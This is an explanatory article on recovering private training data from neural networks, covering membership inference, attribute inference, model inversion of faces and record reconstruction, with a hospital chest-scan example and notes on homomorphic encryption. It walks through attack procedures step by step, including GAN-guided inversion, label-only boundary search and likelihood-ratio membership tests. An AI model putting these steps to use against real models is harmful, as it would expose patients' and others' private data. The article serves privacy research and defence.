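# Recovering Private Data from Trained Neural Networks, and What Homomorphic Encryption Can Protect

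## What can leak from a trained network, and to whom?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. To train it, a computer runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error with a formula called the loss, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many passes. The finished network runs without the examples, but its weights can retain traces of them. Someone who can query the network or read its weights can sometimes recover a person's hidden attribute, a face, a passage of text or a whole record. People often propose homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data that stays encrypted, as the remedy. Whether it helps depends on who holds the decryption key.

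Engineers call it inference when they run a trained network on a new input. A classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, produces one score per class, say 0.93 for pneumonia and 0.07 for no pneumonia, and the class with the highest score becomes the predicted label. (In the names of attacks, such as "membership inference", the word has its everyday sense of deduction.)

Traces of training data remain in a network partly because it memorises some records. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reconstruction attacks, uses the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman's definition of memorisation: the probability that the network classifies a record correctly when trained with it, minus the probability when trained without it. For an ordinary chest scan the difference is close to zero, because the network can learn the same pattern from thousands of similar scans. For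 a patient with a very unusual shadow on the lung it may be large. Feldman also showed that a learner sometimes has to memorise labels to get close to the best possible accuracy, so a developer can't simply remove memorisation.

### One hospital, five parties, three secrets

Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic classifier on its patients' chest scans and runs it on rented cloud machines, where clinics pay to submit scans and receive diagnoses. *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes how this arrangement, called machine learning as a service, puts personal data at risk both when the provider gathers data for training and when the user uploads data to get an answer.

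The first party is the patients whose scans were used in training. The hospital owns the model, the cloud company runs the server, and a clinic is the client that sends queries. The fifth party is an outsider, anyone from a curious stranger with a paid account to a thief with a stolen copy of the weights. One person can fill several of these roles. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of attacks that exploit models' explanations of their outputs, therefore asks researchers to name separately who makes the query, whose record it concerns and who the adversary is. In some of the attacks it reviews, the attacker practises on their own records and then reconstructs another person's record from a leaked report.

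There are three things to protect here, and discussions of "private AI" tend to run them together.

The training data is the hospital's collection of past scans and diagnoses. An insurer might want to know what illness one former patient had, while a rival might only want to know who the patients are. Wu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a company uses a competitor's public model to work out which customers they share.

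The client's query is the scan that a clinic sends today. The person scanned may never have visited the hospital, and the weights contain nothing about them. The cloud company, whose machine processes the scan, is well placed to see it, and so is the hospital if it can see the traffic. The hospital therefore has a secret of its own to protect but could also snoop on the client's query.

The model itself, meaning its weights and architecture, cost money to build, and a competitor would like to have it for the price of some queries. Such copying would harm the hospital but no patient directly. Wu and colleagues cite work by Florian Tramèr and others, who copied what models on the commercial services BigML and Amazon Machine Learning could do, using only the models' outputs.

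### How much the attacker sees

An attacker with white-box access has the weights and the architecture, and so can compute anything the owner could, including the gradient, which describes how the output would change with each small change in the input. With black-box access, the attacker submits inputs and receives scores. With label-only access, the attacker receives only the winning class. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) classifies label-only access as the least informative case. In the hospital example, the clinics have black-box or label-only access, depending on how the hospital designed the service. The cloud company has white-box access if the weights are stored on its machines in readable form.

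*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), counts knowledge of the training data as part of white-box access. That makes sense for attacks that aim to fool a model, but an attacker who already has the training data doesn't need to recover it. Here, white-box access therefore means knowledge of the weights and architecture only.

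Oksuz and colleagues' more serious complaint is that "black-box" covers services that reveal very different amounts of information. Suppose the hospital's service also returns a heat map of the pixels that drove each diagnosis. The weights stay hidden, but some heat maps are the gradient itself, or close to it. In one experiment they review, an attacker who could see gradients needed 10 queries to copy an image classifier to 95% accuracy, while an attacker who saw only labels needed 1,000. A claim that an attack works in the "black-box setting" therefore means little unless it specifies what the service returns.

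### From one bit to a whole record

Four kinds of attack go after the training data. The order below is by how much each reveals.

In *membership inference*, an attacker who already holds a record infers whether it was in the training set. A simple version checks whether the network's loss on the record is lower than its average loss on training examples, since training reduces the loss on those examples. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information, such as a patient's diagnosis when the model comes from a study of people with a rare disease, as Vassilev and colleagues note.

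In *attribute inference*, an attacker who knows some of a person's attributes, perhaps age, sex and diagnosis, uses the model to infer another, such as a genetic variant.

*Model inversion* uses the model's outputs or weights to reconstruct an attribute or a representative example of the training data. Attribute inference through a model is therefore its narrowest form, which Oksuz and colleagues call partial inversion. How much a representative example reveals depends on what the classes are. In a face-recognition network, each class is one person, so a typical member of the class looks like that person. In the hospital's classifier, the class is "pneumonia", and a typical member may be a generic cloudy lung that doesn't match any particular patient. Vassilev and colleagues state that model inversion yields images similar in meaning to the training images but cannot directly reconstruct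 the training data.

*Record reconstruction* recovers a particular training example, such as one patient's scan showing an old rib fracture. Wen and colleagues describe reconstruction as a search problem and membership inference as a decision problem. In principle, an attacker could reconstruct a record by testing every possible image for membership, but there are far too many possible images to test, and no membership test is perfect.

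This ordering ranks leaks by how much information they reveal, not by how much harm they cause. Revealing whether someone took part in a psychiatric study may hurt them more than revealing an unlabelled image of their ribs.

*Model extraction*, the copying of a model's parameters or behaviour through queries, doesn't belong on this scale because its target is the model. It still matters to the patients because, as Wang and Luan (2026) stress in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a successful extraction can enable inversion and training-data recovery. An attacker who began with black-box access now has a copy of the model to examine freely.

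The literature does not use these names consistently. Wu and colleagues found that some papers call attribute inference "model inversion", others call model inversion "reconstruction", and at least one classes membership inference as attribute inference. The ambiguity of "model inversion" causes trouble once encryption is involved. Zhou and colleagues define it as recovery of the training data. Oksuz and colleagues also include recovery of private inputs that clients submit at inference time, and other authors use the term for recovering a model's input from its output. Training data and inference inputs are different secrets, and in the example they belong to different sets of patients. From here on, "model inversion" means only the recovery of training data, and "query recovery" means the recovery of an input such as the clinic's scan.

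### When does a recovered image count?

Judging an attack requires two numbers. The true-positive rate is how often the attack succeeds on real targets, and the false-positive rate is how often it appears to succeed by coincidence, where there was nothing to find. The true-positive rate is not enough by itself, because an attack that always answers "yes, this record was in the training set" catches every member but is worthless, since it gives the same answer for non-members.

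The false-positive rate often matters more than the true-positive rate. Suppose the hospital trained on data from 1,000 people in a city of 100,000, and someone runs a membership attack on the whole city. With a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the attack flags 900 people who were in the training data and 9,900 who were not, so anyone it flags was probably not in the data. With a true-positive rate of only 20% but a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 200 people who were in the data and 99 who were not, so it is right about two-thirds of the people it flags.

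For reconstructions, coincidence takes a less obvious form. Imagine an "attacker" who never touches the model and always submits the same picture, an average-looking chest scan. Count this as a success if the picture lies within some chosen distance of any scan in the training set. Write κ for the chance that one randomly drawn scan lies that close. If the N training scans are independent draws, the chance that none does is (1 − κ)^N, so the constant guess succeeds with probability

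1 − (1 − κ)^N.

With κ at one in a thousand, the chance that a constant guess matches at least one training scan is about 10% for 100 scans, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000, though the guess is no better informed. An attack is evidence of leakage only to the extent that it beats such a guess. Naming the target scan beforehand also helps, because the constant guess then succeeds with probability κ regardless of the training set's size.

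Researchers on face reconstruction have mostly used a different test, attack accuracy, which is the share of reconstructions that an independent classifier assigns to the targeted person. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that this test counts too many failed reconstructions as successes. The classifier is trained on the same task and the same private photographs as the model under attack, so an image tuned to score highly on one tends to score highly on the other, whether or not it looks like anybody. They tested this on reconstructions that did not resemble their target and, for comparison, on ordinary photographs of strangers with randomly assigned identities. In one set-up, the classifier identified 89% of the failed reconstructions as the target, but matched under 1% of the strangers' photographs to their assigned identities.

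They then re-scored 27 attack set-ups with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that compared each reconstruction with real photographs of the person. One attack fell from a reported 91% to 28%, and none reached 80%. Gemini also made mistakes on real photographs, accepting about 4% of mismatched pairs and failing to confirm about 6% of true ones, but these errors are too small to explain a 63-point gap. It seems safe to conclude that the older headline figures are exaggerated, though producing a recognisable person in 28% of attempts is still a concern.

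Even access to the weights doesn't guarantee that an attacker can recover the training data. One family of white-box attacks searches for a set of inputs that satisfies equations linking the weights of a fully trained network of a certain type to its training data. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that infinitely many sets can satisfy those equations. For instance, one can replace a true training point with two false ones, one on each side of it, provided they activate the same neurons and get the same classification. When the training data does not fill every dimension of the input space, some of the false sets are arbitrarily far from the real one. An attacker with no other knowledge cannot tell which set is real.

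Real attackers usually know something about the data, if only the range of pixel values or what lungs generally look like. In experiments by Refael and colleagues, the attack worked less well as that knowledge got weaker. But prior knowledge also makes it harder to tell whether the model leaked anything. An image generator trained on public chest scans will produce realistic lungs without using the hospital's model, so a realistic image isn't evidence of a leak.

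### Encrypted when?

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which only someone with the right key can decrypt. When a company promises that data "is encrypted", it may be referring to any of three stages in how the data is handled.

Encryption in storage applies to saved files, such as the hospital's archive of scans or the file of weights on the cloud company's disk. Software decrypts a file before using its contents. Encryption in transit applies to data sent between computers. The clinic's computer and the server agree on a key, the scan crosses the internet as ciphertext, and the server decrypts it on arrival.

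A server that runs the classifier in the ordinary way needs both the scan and the weights in readable form in its memory while it computes. With encryption during computation, the server works on ciphertext and produces ciphertext. Homomorphic encryption is one way to do this. The designer of the service has to choose who holds the key to each secret separately. The clinic could hold the key to its scan and the resulting diagnosis, or the hospital could hold a key to the weights.

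## How does an attacker infer an attribute or a face from a model's answers?

The term "model inversion" comes from a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients; too little leaves a risk of stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Some of the difference is genetic, so researchers publish formulas that predict a patient's dose from age, height, other medicines and the variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) ran such a formula backwards to see whether a patient's dose would reveal which variants they had.

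The researchers used patient records that an international consortium had gathered at 21 sites in nine countries. These records are public and carry no names, so they were a convenient substitute for private hospital records. The researchers fitted a linear regression (a weighted sum of a patient's attributes) to data from 2,644 patients and held back another 853 for comparison.

The attacker has the formula, the target's stable dose, and either the target's age, race, height and weight or everything in the target's record except the genotype. The attacker also knows how common each value of each attribute is among the patients, and how large the formula's errors tend to be. Researchers often publish both with the formula.

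The attack tries each genotype in turn. The attacker fills in the missing field, runs the formula and compares the predicted dose with the dose the patient really takes. A genotype gains weight if the prediction comes close, and also if the genotype is common. For a known dose y and a candidate genotype g,

P(g | y) ∝ P(g) × P(y | g).

P(g) is the prior, the share of patients with genotype g. P(y | g) is the likelihood, the chance of seeing dose y in a patient with that genotype. If the formula's errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood falls as the dose gets further from the prediction.

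VKORC1 comes in three combinations, G/G, A/G and A/A. Suppose their priors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target's dose has likelihoods of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 under them. The products are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.02, and dividing each by their total, 0.23, gives posteriors of about 0.26, 0.65 and 0.09. Knowing the dose therefore changes the attacker's best guess from G/G to A/G, at odds of roughly two to one. If the attacker doesn't know the patient's weight, they repeat the calculation for every possible weight and add up the results, counting each weight according to how common it is.

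On the real data, always guessing the most common VKORC1 combination is right for 36% of patients. The attack was right for up to 58%, about 5 points below a model that the researchers fitted directly to the patients' records to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the directly fitted model was more accurate than always guessing the most common combination, which is right for 75% of patients.

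### Leakage, or population statistics?

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the patient took part in the study, so it would also work on someone who started taking warfarin years after the formula appeared. When Fredrikson and colleagues ran it on the held-back patients, accuracy on VKORC1 was about 3 points lower than on the patients used to fit the formula. On average, the gap persisted when they split the data in 100 other ways. So of the 22 points that the attack gained over guessing, roughly 19 come from a relation between gene and dose that holds for warfarin patients in general, and about 3 come from the formula having been fitted to these particular patients.

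Some researchers wouldn't count the 19 points as a privacy violation. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) made the general argument in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a reply to a study of the US census. Medical research has shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr S smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk, even though researchers established the link without his data. They argue that if this conclusion violated his privacy, science itself would count as a privacy attack.

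Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, accept the distinction but don't find it reassuring. The smoking argument works because everybody already knows the pattern. When the attacker learns the pattern from the model, the model has exposed the patient to an inference the attacker could not otherwise have made, and the patient is equally exposed whether or not their own record was in the training set. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, give the example of a health app that recommends insulin. A third party who sees the recommendation on a shared screen and knows the user's age, gender and height can narrow down the user's body mass index.

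Much of this dispute is about remedies. A patient could have avoided the 3-point leak by staying out of the study, and a training method that limits each record's influence could have reduced it. Neither step would do much about the other 19 points, because those depend on what warfarin patients have in common. Only withholding or blurring the formula would remove them, and that would also remove whatever benefit the formula provides. A hospital therefore can't determine which problem it has from an attack's overall accuracy.

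To test whether an attack learns anything from the model, a researcher needs a control, such as an attacker without access to the model. With a sample of similar people, that attacker can predict a missing value from a person's other attributes. Statisticians use the same method, called imputation, to fill gaps in survey records. Jayaraman and Evans ran this comparison on census data and Texas hospital records. The black-box attacks from earlier papers revealed no more than imputation did, and several often did worse than always guessing the most common value.

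By this standard, the warfarin baseline looks too easy to beat. VKORC1 variants differ in frequency between ethnic groups, so an attacker with genetic reference data and the patient's recorded race might have beaten 36% without any dosing formula.

But imputation needs data, and Jayaraman and Evans varied how much the attacker had. In one test, each attacker picked the 100 hospital patients it judged most likely to be Hispanic. The white-box attacker looked for the neurons whose activity correlated best with that attribute. The table shows the share of picks that were correct.

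| Similar records the attacker already holds | Imputation without the model | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the differences among the three are within the 4 or 5 points by which results vary between runs. With 50, access to the weights doubles the attacker's precision. Yet Jayaraman and Evans also found that the inference risk was the same for people inside and outside the training set, so the model mostly leaked information about the population. These findings partly support both sides, because the attack was statistical inference but a poorly informed attacker couldn't have managed it without the model.

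*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) distinguishes "ideal" imputation, which uses a sample that matches the target population exactly, from "practical" imputation, which uses a sample that has drifted away from it. In the groups most exposed to attribute inference, practical imputation tended to do worse than attacks on the model, and the paper treats that margin as proof of leakage. The margin is a fair measure of what a realistic attacker gains from the model, but it isn't evidence that any particular training record leaked, because practical imputation is handicapped by a sample that doesn't match the population.

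A twin model is a better control for distinguishing memorisation from general regularities. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) describes a test that compares the target model with a twin that has the same design and training settings but was trained on different data. An attack that works equally well on both models is exploiting general regularities, while one that works consistently better on the target suggests memorisation. The test only works if both datasets come from the same population, since the gap may otherwise just reflect population differences.

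Some models do leak information about the people in their training data. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) attacked two decision trees that users had published on BigML. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, and each path through the questions ends in a prediction. One of the trees came from a survey on how Americans like their steak, which had also asked whether they had ever cheated on a partner. BigML published the number of respondents on each path. An attacker who used these counts and knew a person's other answers could identify 21% of the respondents who had admitted cheating, or about 12 people out of 57, with no false positives. On a much larger survey, with a question about X-rated films, the attack again produced no false positives but found under 1% of those who had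 answered yes, perhaps 20 people.

The researchers then built new trees from random halves of each survey. The attack's precision was far lower for the people they had left out, probably because a path that only two or three respondents followed describes hardly anyone else.

### A face from a confidence score

An attacker can easily try every candidate for a gene with three combinations, but not for a small grey photograph, which has about 10,000 pixels, each with a range of possible brightness values. For faces, Fredrikson and colleagues used a gradient search instead in the same 2015 paper.

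In this attack, the attacker has a face classifier and the name of one person it recognises. Starting from a blank image, the attacker computes the classifier's confidence that the image shows the target, along with the gradient of that confidence with respect to every pixel. They then shift each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence, and repeat the process for up to 5,000 rounds. Ordinary training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights, whereas this attack keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the image.

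The classifiers were trained on seven photographs of each of 40 people. The researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to match each reconstructed face to one of five photographs or to say that the person wasn't among them. For the simplest classifier, the workers answered correctly 75% of the time. When the person was among the five, they picked the right photograph in up to 87% of cases. Random guessing among the six answers would have been right less than 20% of the time. Reconstructions from two networks with hidden layers were fainter and blurrier, but the workers still did at least twice as well as guessing.

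The researchers also reported close to 95% for "skilled" workers, defined as those who had completed at least five tasks with at least 75% accuracy. The figure is partly a result of selecting workers by their accuracy. Picking someone from a line-up of five is also easier than searching a city for a stranger.

The attack worked best on the simplest classifier, softmax regression, because the model has no hidden layers. It holds one weight per pixel for each person, and it scores a photograph by multiplying each pixel by its weight and summing the results. One person's weights therefore form a picture, a sort of template that training built from the photographs. The gradient of the target's confidence is that template minus a weighted average of everyone's templates, so each step of the search adds roughly the target's template to an image that started blank. For this model the search took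 1.4 seconds. A network with hidden layers spreads the same information across thousands of units whose individual weights don't look like a face.

### Searching among faces instead of pixels

In *The Secret Revealer* (2020), Zhang and colleagues wrote that attempts to invert neural networks, even simple ones, had so far failed to produce convincing results. A modern face classifier might take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers. Almost every combination of those numbers looks like static. Realistic faces occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Mathematicians picture that part as a thin curved surface, or manifold.

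Training constrains a classifier's scores only near that surface. Elsewhere the scores can be almost anything, and the classifier gives the target's name with near-certainty to many images that look like noise or smears to a person. Nothing keeps a gradient search over pixels near the surface, so it ends at one of these images. Ho and colleagues note that such a failed reconstruction meets the formal definition of a "Type I adversarial example", an input that a classifier keeps in a class although an ideal observer would not.

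Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to search only among images that look like faces. It goes as follows.

1. The attacker collects public photographs of faces. They need not include anyone from the private training set.
2. On these photographs the attacker trains a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks with opposite goals. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator D learns to tell such images from real photographs, and the generator learns to fool it.
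3. The attacker picks a random z, generates a face and runs the target classifier f on it. A loss measures how far the classifier is from naming the chosen person, y.
4. The attacker traces the gradient of this loss back through the classifier and then through the generator, adjusts z, and generates the next face. The weights of both networks stay fixed.
5. After many such steps from many starting points, the attacker keeps the best candidates. A sensible check is to crop or shift each image a little and see whether it keeps its score, since a face should survive that and a fragile pattern often won't.

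The search in steps 3 and 4 looks for

z* = argmin over z of [ L_cls(f(G(z)), y) + λ · L_prior(z) ].

L_cls is the identity loss, which in a simple version is the negative of the classifier's raw score for y. L_prior penalises unrealistic images, for instance those the discriminator scores as unrealistic, and λ sets the weight of realism relative to resemblance.

Struppek and colleagues turned this into the Plug and Play attack in 2022, using StyleGAN-2, a generator of high-resolution faces. They also changed the identity loss. Smith, Torp and Breuer explain why in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026). The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the classifier's confidence in the target. Its gradient with respect to the target's raw score has size 1 − p, which falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.001 at p = 0.999. The search therefore nearly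 stops once the classifier's confidence is high, even if the face is still a poor likeness. Plug and Play instead uses Poincaré loss, whose gradient doesn't fade in this way.

In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) tested Plug and Play on three kinds of classifier and two sets of celebrity photographs, using a generator trained on a public face collection. Attack accuracies ranged from 71% to 86%. These figures come from the automatic test that, as Ho and colleagues showed, accepts many failed reconstructions. Using an evaluating classifier with a different design helps only a little. In a further check by Ho and colleagues, one such classifier still accepted 74% of the failures. The test can also reject successful reconstructions. Smith and colleagues used two evaluators to score the same reconstructions from a classifier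 hardened against adversarial examples. The usual evaluator recognised the target in 43% of them, and an evaluator hardened in the same way as the classifier recognised it in 90%. Published attack accuracies are therefore rough at best, and comparisons between different kinds of target model are even less reliable.

Why does the generator help so much? One might suppose that it merely makes the output prettier. Peng and colleagues found that it also cleans up the signal from the classifier. They looked at the gradient of the identity loss with respect to the pixels and found it mostly noise. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is

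∇_z L = Jᵀ ∇_x L,

where x is the image and J is the generator's Jacobian, a table of how much each pixel changes when each number in z changes. Suppose a very limited generator could vary faces in only two ways, age and width of jaw. The gradient over 150,528 pixel values would then reduce to two numbers, one for how much the loss would change with age and one for how much it would change with the jaw. Everything in the gradient that amounts to static disappears, because no setting of z produces static. In geometric terms, the generator projects the gradient onto the directions that run along the surface of faces.

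Peng and colleagues measured how much of the gradient survives by dividing the length of its projection by its full length. For a random direction, this ratio is about √(k/d), where k is the number of values in z and d is the number in the image. With k = 512 and d = 150,528, that is about 0.06. The ratio for gradients from ordinarily trained classifiers was only slightly higher. These gradients therefore contain a little information about what the target looks like, but a pixel search loses it.

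Peng and colleagues then predicted that classifiers whose gradients lie closer to the surface would be easier to invert. They retrained a face classifier to raise its alignment score from 0.18 to 0.25 and then to 0.34, and attack accuracy rose from 78% to 80% and 81%, even though the classifier had become slightly less accurate. At a score of 0.41, attack accuracy fell to 70%, which they attributed to the classifier's loss of accuracy. These results support the prediction only weakly, and their other experiment is more persuasive. Without changing the classifier, they averaged the gradient at each step of Plug and Play over 50 slightly cropped, flipped or rotated copies of the image, so that noise would cancel and any consistent signal would remain. Attack accuracy rose by 5 to 13 points in all six combinations of classifier and dataset, though the attack took about 1.6 to 3 times as much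 computing time.

### Attacks without the weights

The attacks so far need gradients, which normally require white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can estimate a gradient by slightly changing one input value at a time and measuring how the score changes. Fredrikson and colleagues did this in 2015, using two queries per pixel. For the simplest classifier, the recovered faces were identical to those from the white-box attack. For the networks with hidden layers, they calculated that recovering one face would take 50 to 80 days.

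A generator also reduces the number of queries. The attacker adjusts 512 numbers instead of 150,528, so one gradient estimate takes about a thousand queries, compared with 300,000 for a pixel search. Jin and colleagues also review other black-box attacks that avoid estimating the target's gradient. Some train a surrogate model on the service's answers alongside the generator, and others build information from the answers into the generator itself. The attacker can compute a surrogate's gradients without querying the service, so a small model extraction becomes the first stage of the inversion.

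Kahla and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can nudge a generated face toward the target even when the service returns only a name. The attacker starts with a face that already gets the target's name. Nearly every small change leaves that name the same, and there is no score to show whether the change helped. So the attacker takes steps of a fixed length from the current z in many random directions and queries each result. Suppose 30 steps out of 100 produce a face that no longer gets the target's name, and most of those 30 make the face older. The edge of the class must lie in that direction, so the attacker makes the face younger. When no step of that length changes the name any more, the attacker repeats the process with longer steps.

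The attacker starts the search by generating random faces until the classifier gives one the target's name. The search ends at a face that can change a good deal in any direction and still get that name, so distance from the edge of the class replaces the missing confidence score. When Jin and colleagues ran this attack on a face classifier with no defences, it had a 73% success rate. Rounding scores to the nearest 0.1 was enough to stop the black-box attack of 2015, but it can't stop this attack, which doesn't use scores.

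### What comes back

All the face attacks search for an image that the model assigns to the target class, and their loss has no term for matching a particular photograph. They therefore usually produce a likeness of the target, in a pose, light and background that may not occur in any training picture. Recovering an actual training record takes other methods. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (2025) criticises the usual measures, attack accuracy and distance to the nearest private image, for ignoring variety. An attack that returns one good likeness 50 times can score as well as one that recovers 50 different photographs, although the second is a greater threat.

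The 2015 attack began its search with a blank image and used no outside pictures, so every recognisable feature in its blurry faces came from the model. Modern reconstructions are sharp because a generator supplies the skin, hair and lighting, while the classifier only guides what it generates. This makes it harder to tell how much of the likeness comes from the classifier.

The classifier's steering must still matter, because public faces alone seldom match the right person, as Ho and colleagues' control test with strangers' photographs showed. When people who know the target agree that a reconstruction looks like them, the classifier very probably supplied the resemblance. It may not have supplied every detail, though. If the reconstruction has a beard, the target may have one, or beards may be common among the generator's faces with that jaw and hairline. To check, an attacker could repeat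 the search with a generator trained on a different public collection, or attack an otherwise identical classifier that never saw the target, and see whether the beard still appears.

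## When can actual training records be recovered?

A model inversion attack on a face classifier produces a likeness of its target, which may not match any photograph in the training set. To recover an actual record, such as a scan showing one patient's old rib fracture, an attacker needs the network to have memorised details specific to that record.

A network can memorise its records and still resist model inversion. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, shuffled the labels on a collection of face photographs, so that each "person" became a random mixture of people, and trained a classifier on the result. No pattern connects such labels to faces, so the network could only learn them one photograph at a time. It labelled 99.6% of the training photographs correctly, but only 0.1% of new ones. When they ran Plug and Play,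 a model inversion attack, the reconstructions were much further from the training photographs than those from a normal classifier (a distance of 1.25 instead of 0.77, as measured by a face-recognition network). However, a class of unrelated people has no typical member, so an attack that looks for one was likely to fail, and an attack on single records might still work.

### Which records does a network memorise?

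Feldman's measure of memorisation compares a network trained with a record to one trained without it. Unusual records score high because, under the usual loss, a record changes the weights less as the network grows more confident in the right answer for it. When a network is trained to recognise pneumonia in lung scans, every scan changes the weights at first. Once the network can recognise ordinary pneumonia, thousands of ordinary scans have almost no effect, and most of the remaining change comes from unusual scans, such as one with a very unusual shadow on the lung. No other scan has that shadow, so training can lower the loss on that scan only by fitting the weights to it individually, which it will do given enough weights and enough passes over the data.

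Because a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text rather than a diagnosis, researchers measure how much its loss on a passage changes when the passage is in the training set, as *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) explains.

Repetition has a similar effect to rarity, since a record that appears 50 times contributes to the weight updates 50 times in each pass. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) lists duplication as a known cause of memorisation, and cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. The range is wide partly because the estimates come from different models, datasets and methods. Duplicates also complicate Feldman's measure, because deleting one copy out of 50 changes almost nothing. The measure therefore comes out near zero unless the researcher deletes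 all 50.

Typical records can be at greater risk than rare ones. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) tracked when an image generator first reproduced each example during training, and found that typical examples appeared before unusual ones. The generator also reproduced fragments of examples before any whole one. It sees common fragments more often, which may be why examples made of them appear first. A hospital that publishes a generator of synthetic scans therefore can't assume that its ordinary patients' scans are safe from recovery.

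### Testing for a single record

Membership inference recovers only one bit about a record, which is whether it was in the training data. The obvious test flags any record on which the network's loss is low, so it can wrongly flag easy records. For example, a competent network has a low loss on an ordinary healthy scan even if it wasn't trained on that scan. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that tests that don't correct for difficulty can't reliably tell easy records outside the training data from hard records in it.

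*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) corrected for this with a likelihood-ratio test that sets a separate standard for each record.

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the training set and trains many networks of the same design as the target. Some of them train on the record in question and the others don't.
2. The attacker runs each network on the record and notes a score for how well it fits. This produces one group of scores from networks that saw the record and another from networks that didn't.
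3. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group.
4. The attacker runs the target network on the record and checks which curve its score, s, fits better.

The test statistic is

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²),

where N is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance. Suppose that higher scores mean a better fit and that every curve has a standard deviation of 1. For the unusual scan, networks that never saw it average 1 and networks that did average 4. The target scores 3.5, so Λ is about 20 and the scan was very probably in the training set. For an ordinary scan the averages are 5.0 and 5.2. The target scores 5.5, and Λ is 1.08, which is hardly any evidence. The obvious test would have ranked the ordinary scan as the likelier member, because 5.5 is higher than 3.5.

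If the two curves are accurate, no other test on the same score identifies more members at a given false-positive rate. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) explains that this follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. However, estimating the curves accurately requires many extra networks. Carlini and colleagues reported that most earlier attacks did poorly at low false-positive rates, and that their own attack was ten times as powerful at those rates.

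### Membership in a language model's training data

Training even one large language model is expensive, so for years nobody ran this test on such models at scale. Researchers used cheaper tests, and some reported good results by comparing old documents, which the model had seen, with documents written after its training ended. But old and new documents also differ in topic and style, and Das and colleagues showed that classifiers with no access to the model could beat the published attacks on such benchmarks.

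Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested a compute-intensive form of membership inference. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and used 128 other models to attack each target. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random member of the training set gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. When they trained the models in the typical way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, no attack reached 0.7.

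An attacker can also learn that a passage was in a model's training data even if the model cannot recite it. Of the 1,000 passages that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Hayes and colleagues then measured how readily the model would produce the second half of each passage when given the first. For the easiest of the 713, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting the second half.

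These models were small and built for the experiment. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested a model with a real training recipe, OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's training data and the exact order in which it is used. The researchers paired documents by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert. They then reran the last 50 billion tokens of training (a token is a word or part of one). The institute's own run, which used the same data without the inserted documents, served as the comparison.

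Training on a document once raised the model's probability for each of its tokens by about 2% on average, and in 85% of pairs the inserted document gained more than its partner. The effect is real, but it does little to reveal whether a particular document was in the training data. Even with the twin for comparison, which no real attacker would have, the main test identified 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one in 500 of the documents tested were a member, more than 99% of the flagged documents would not be members.

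This is difficult because documents vary and training on some papers improves the model's predictions for others. Predictions for arXiv papers that the researchers never inserted improved by almost twice as much as an inserted paper's advantage over its partner, presumably because the model had trained on so many similar papers. With the warfarin formula, too, most of what the attacker learned about a patient came from other patients' data.

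With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Collections are far easier to detect than individual documents. With 13 matched pairs, an attacker who had a close twin and suitable unseen documents had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. A publisher with a large catalogue might meet these conditions, but a patient with one letter couldn't.

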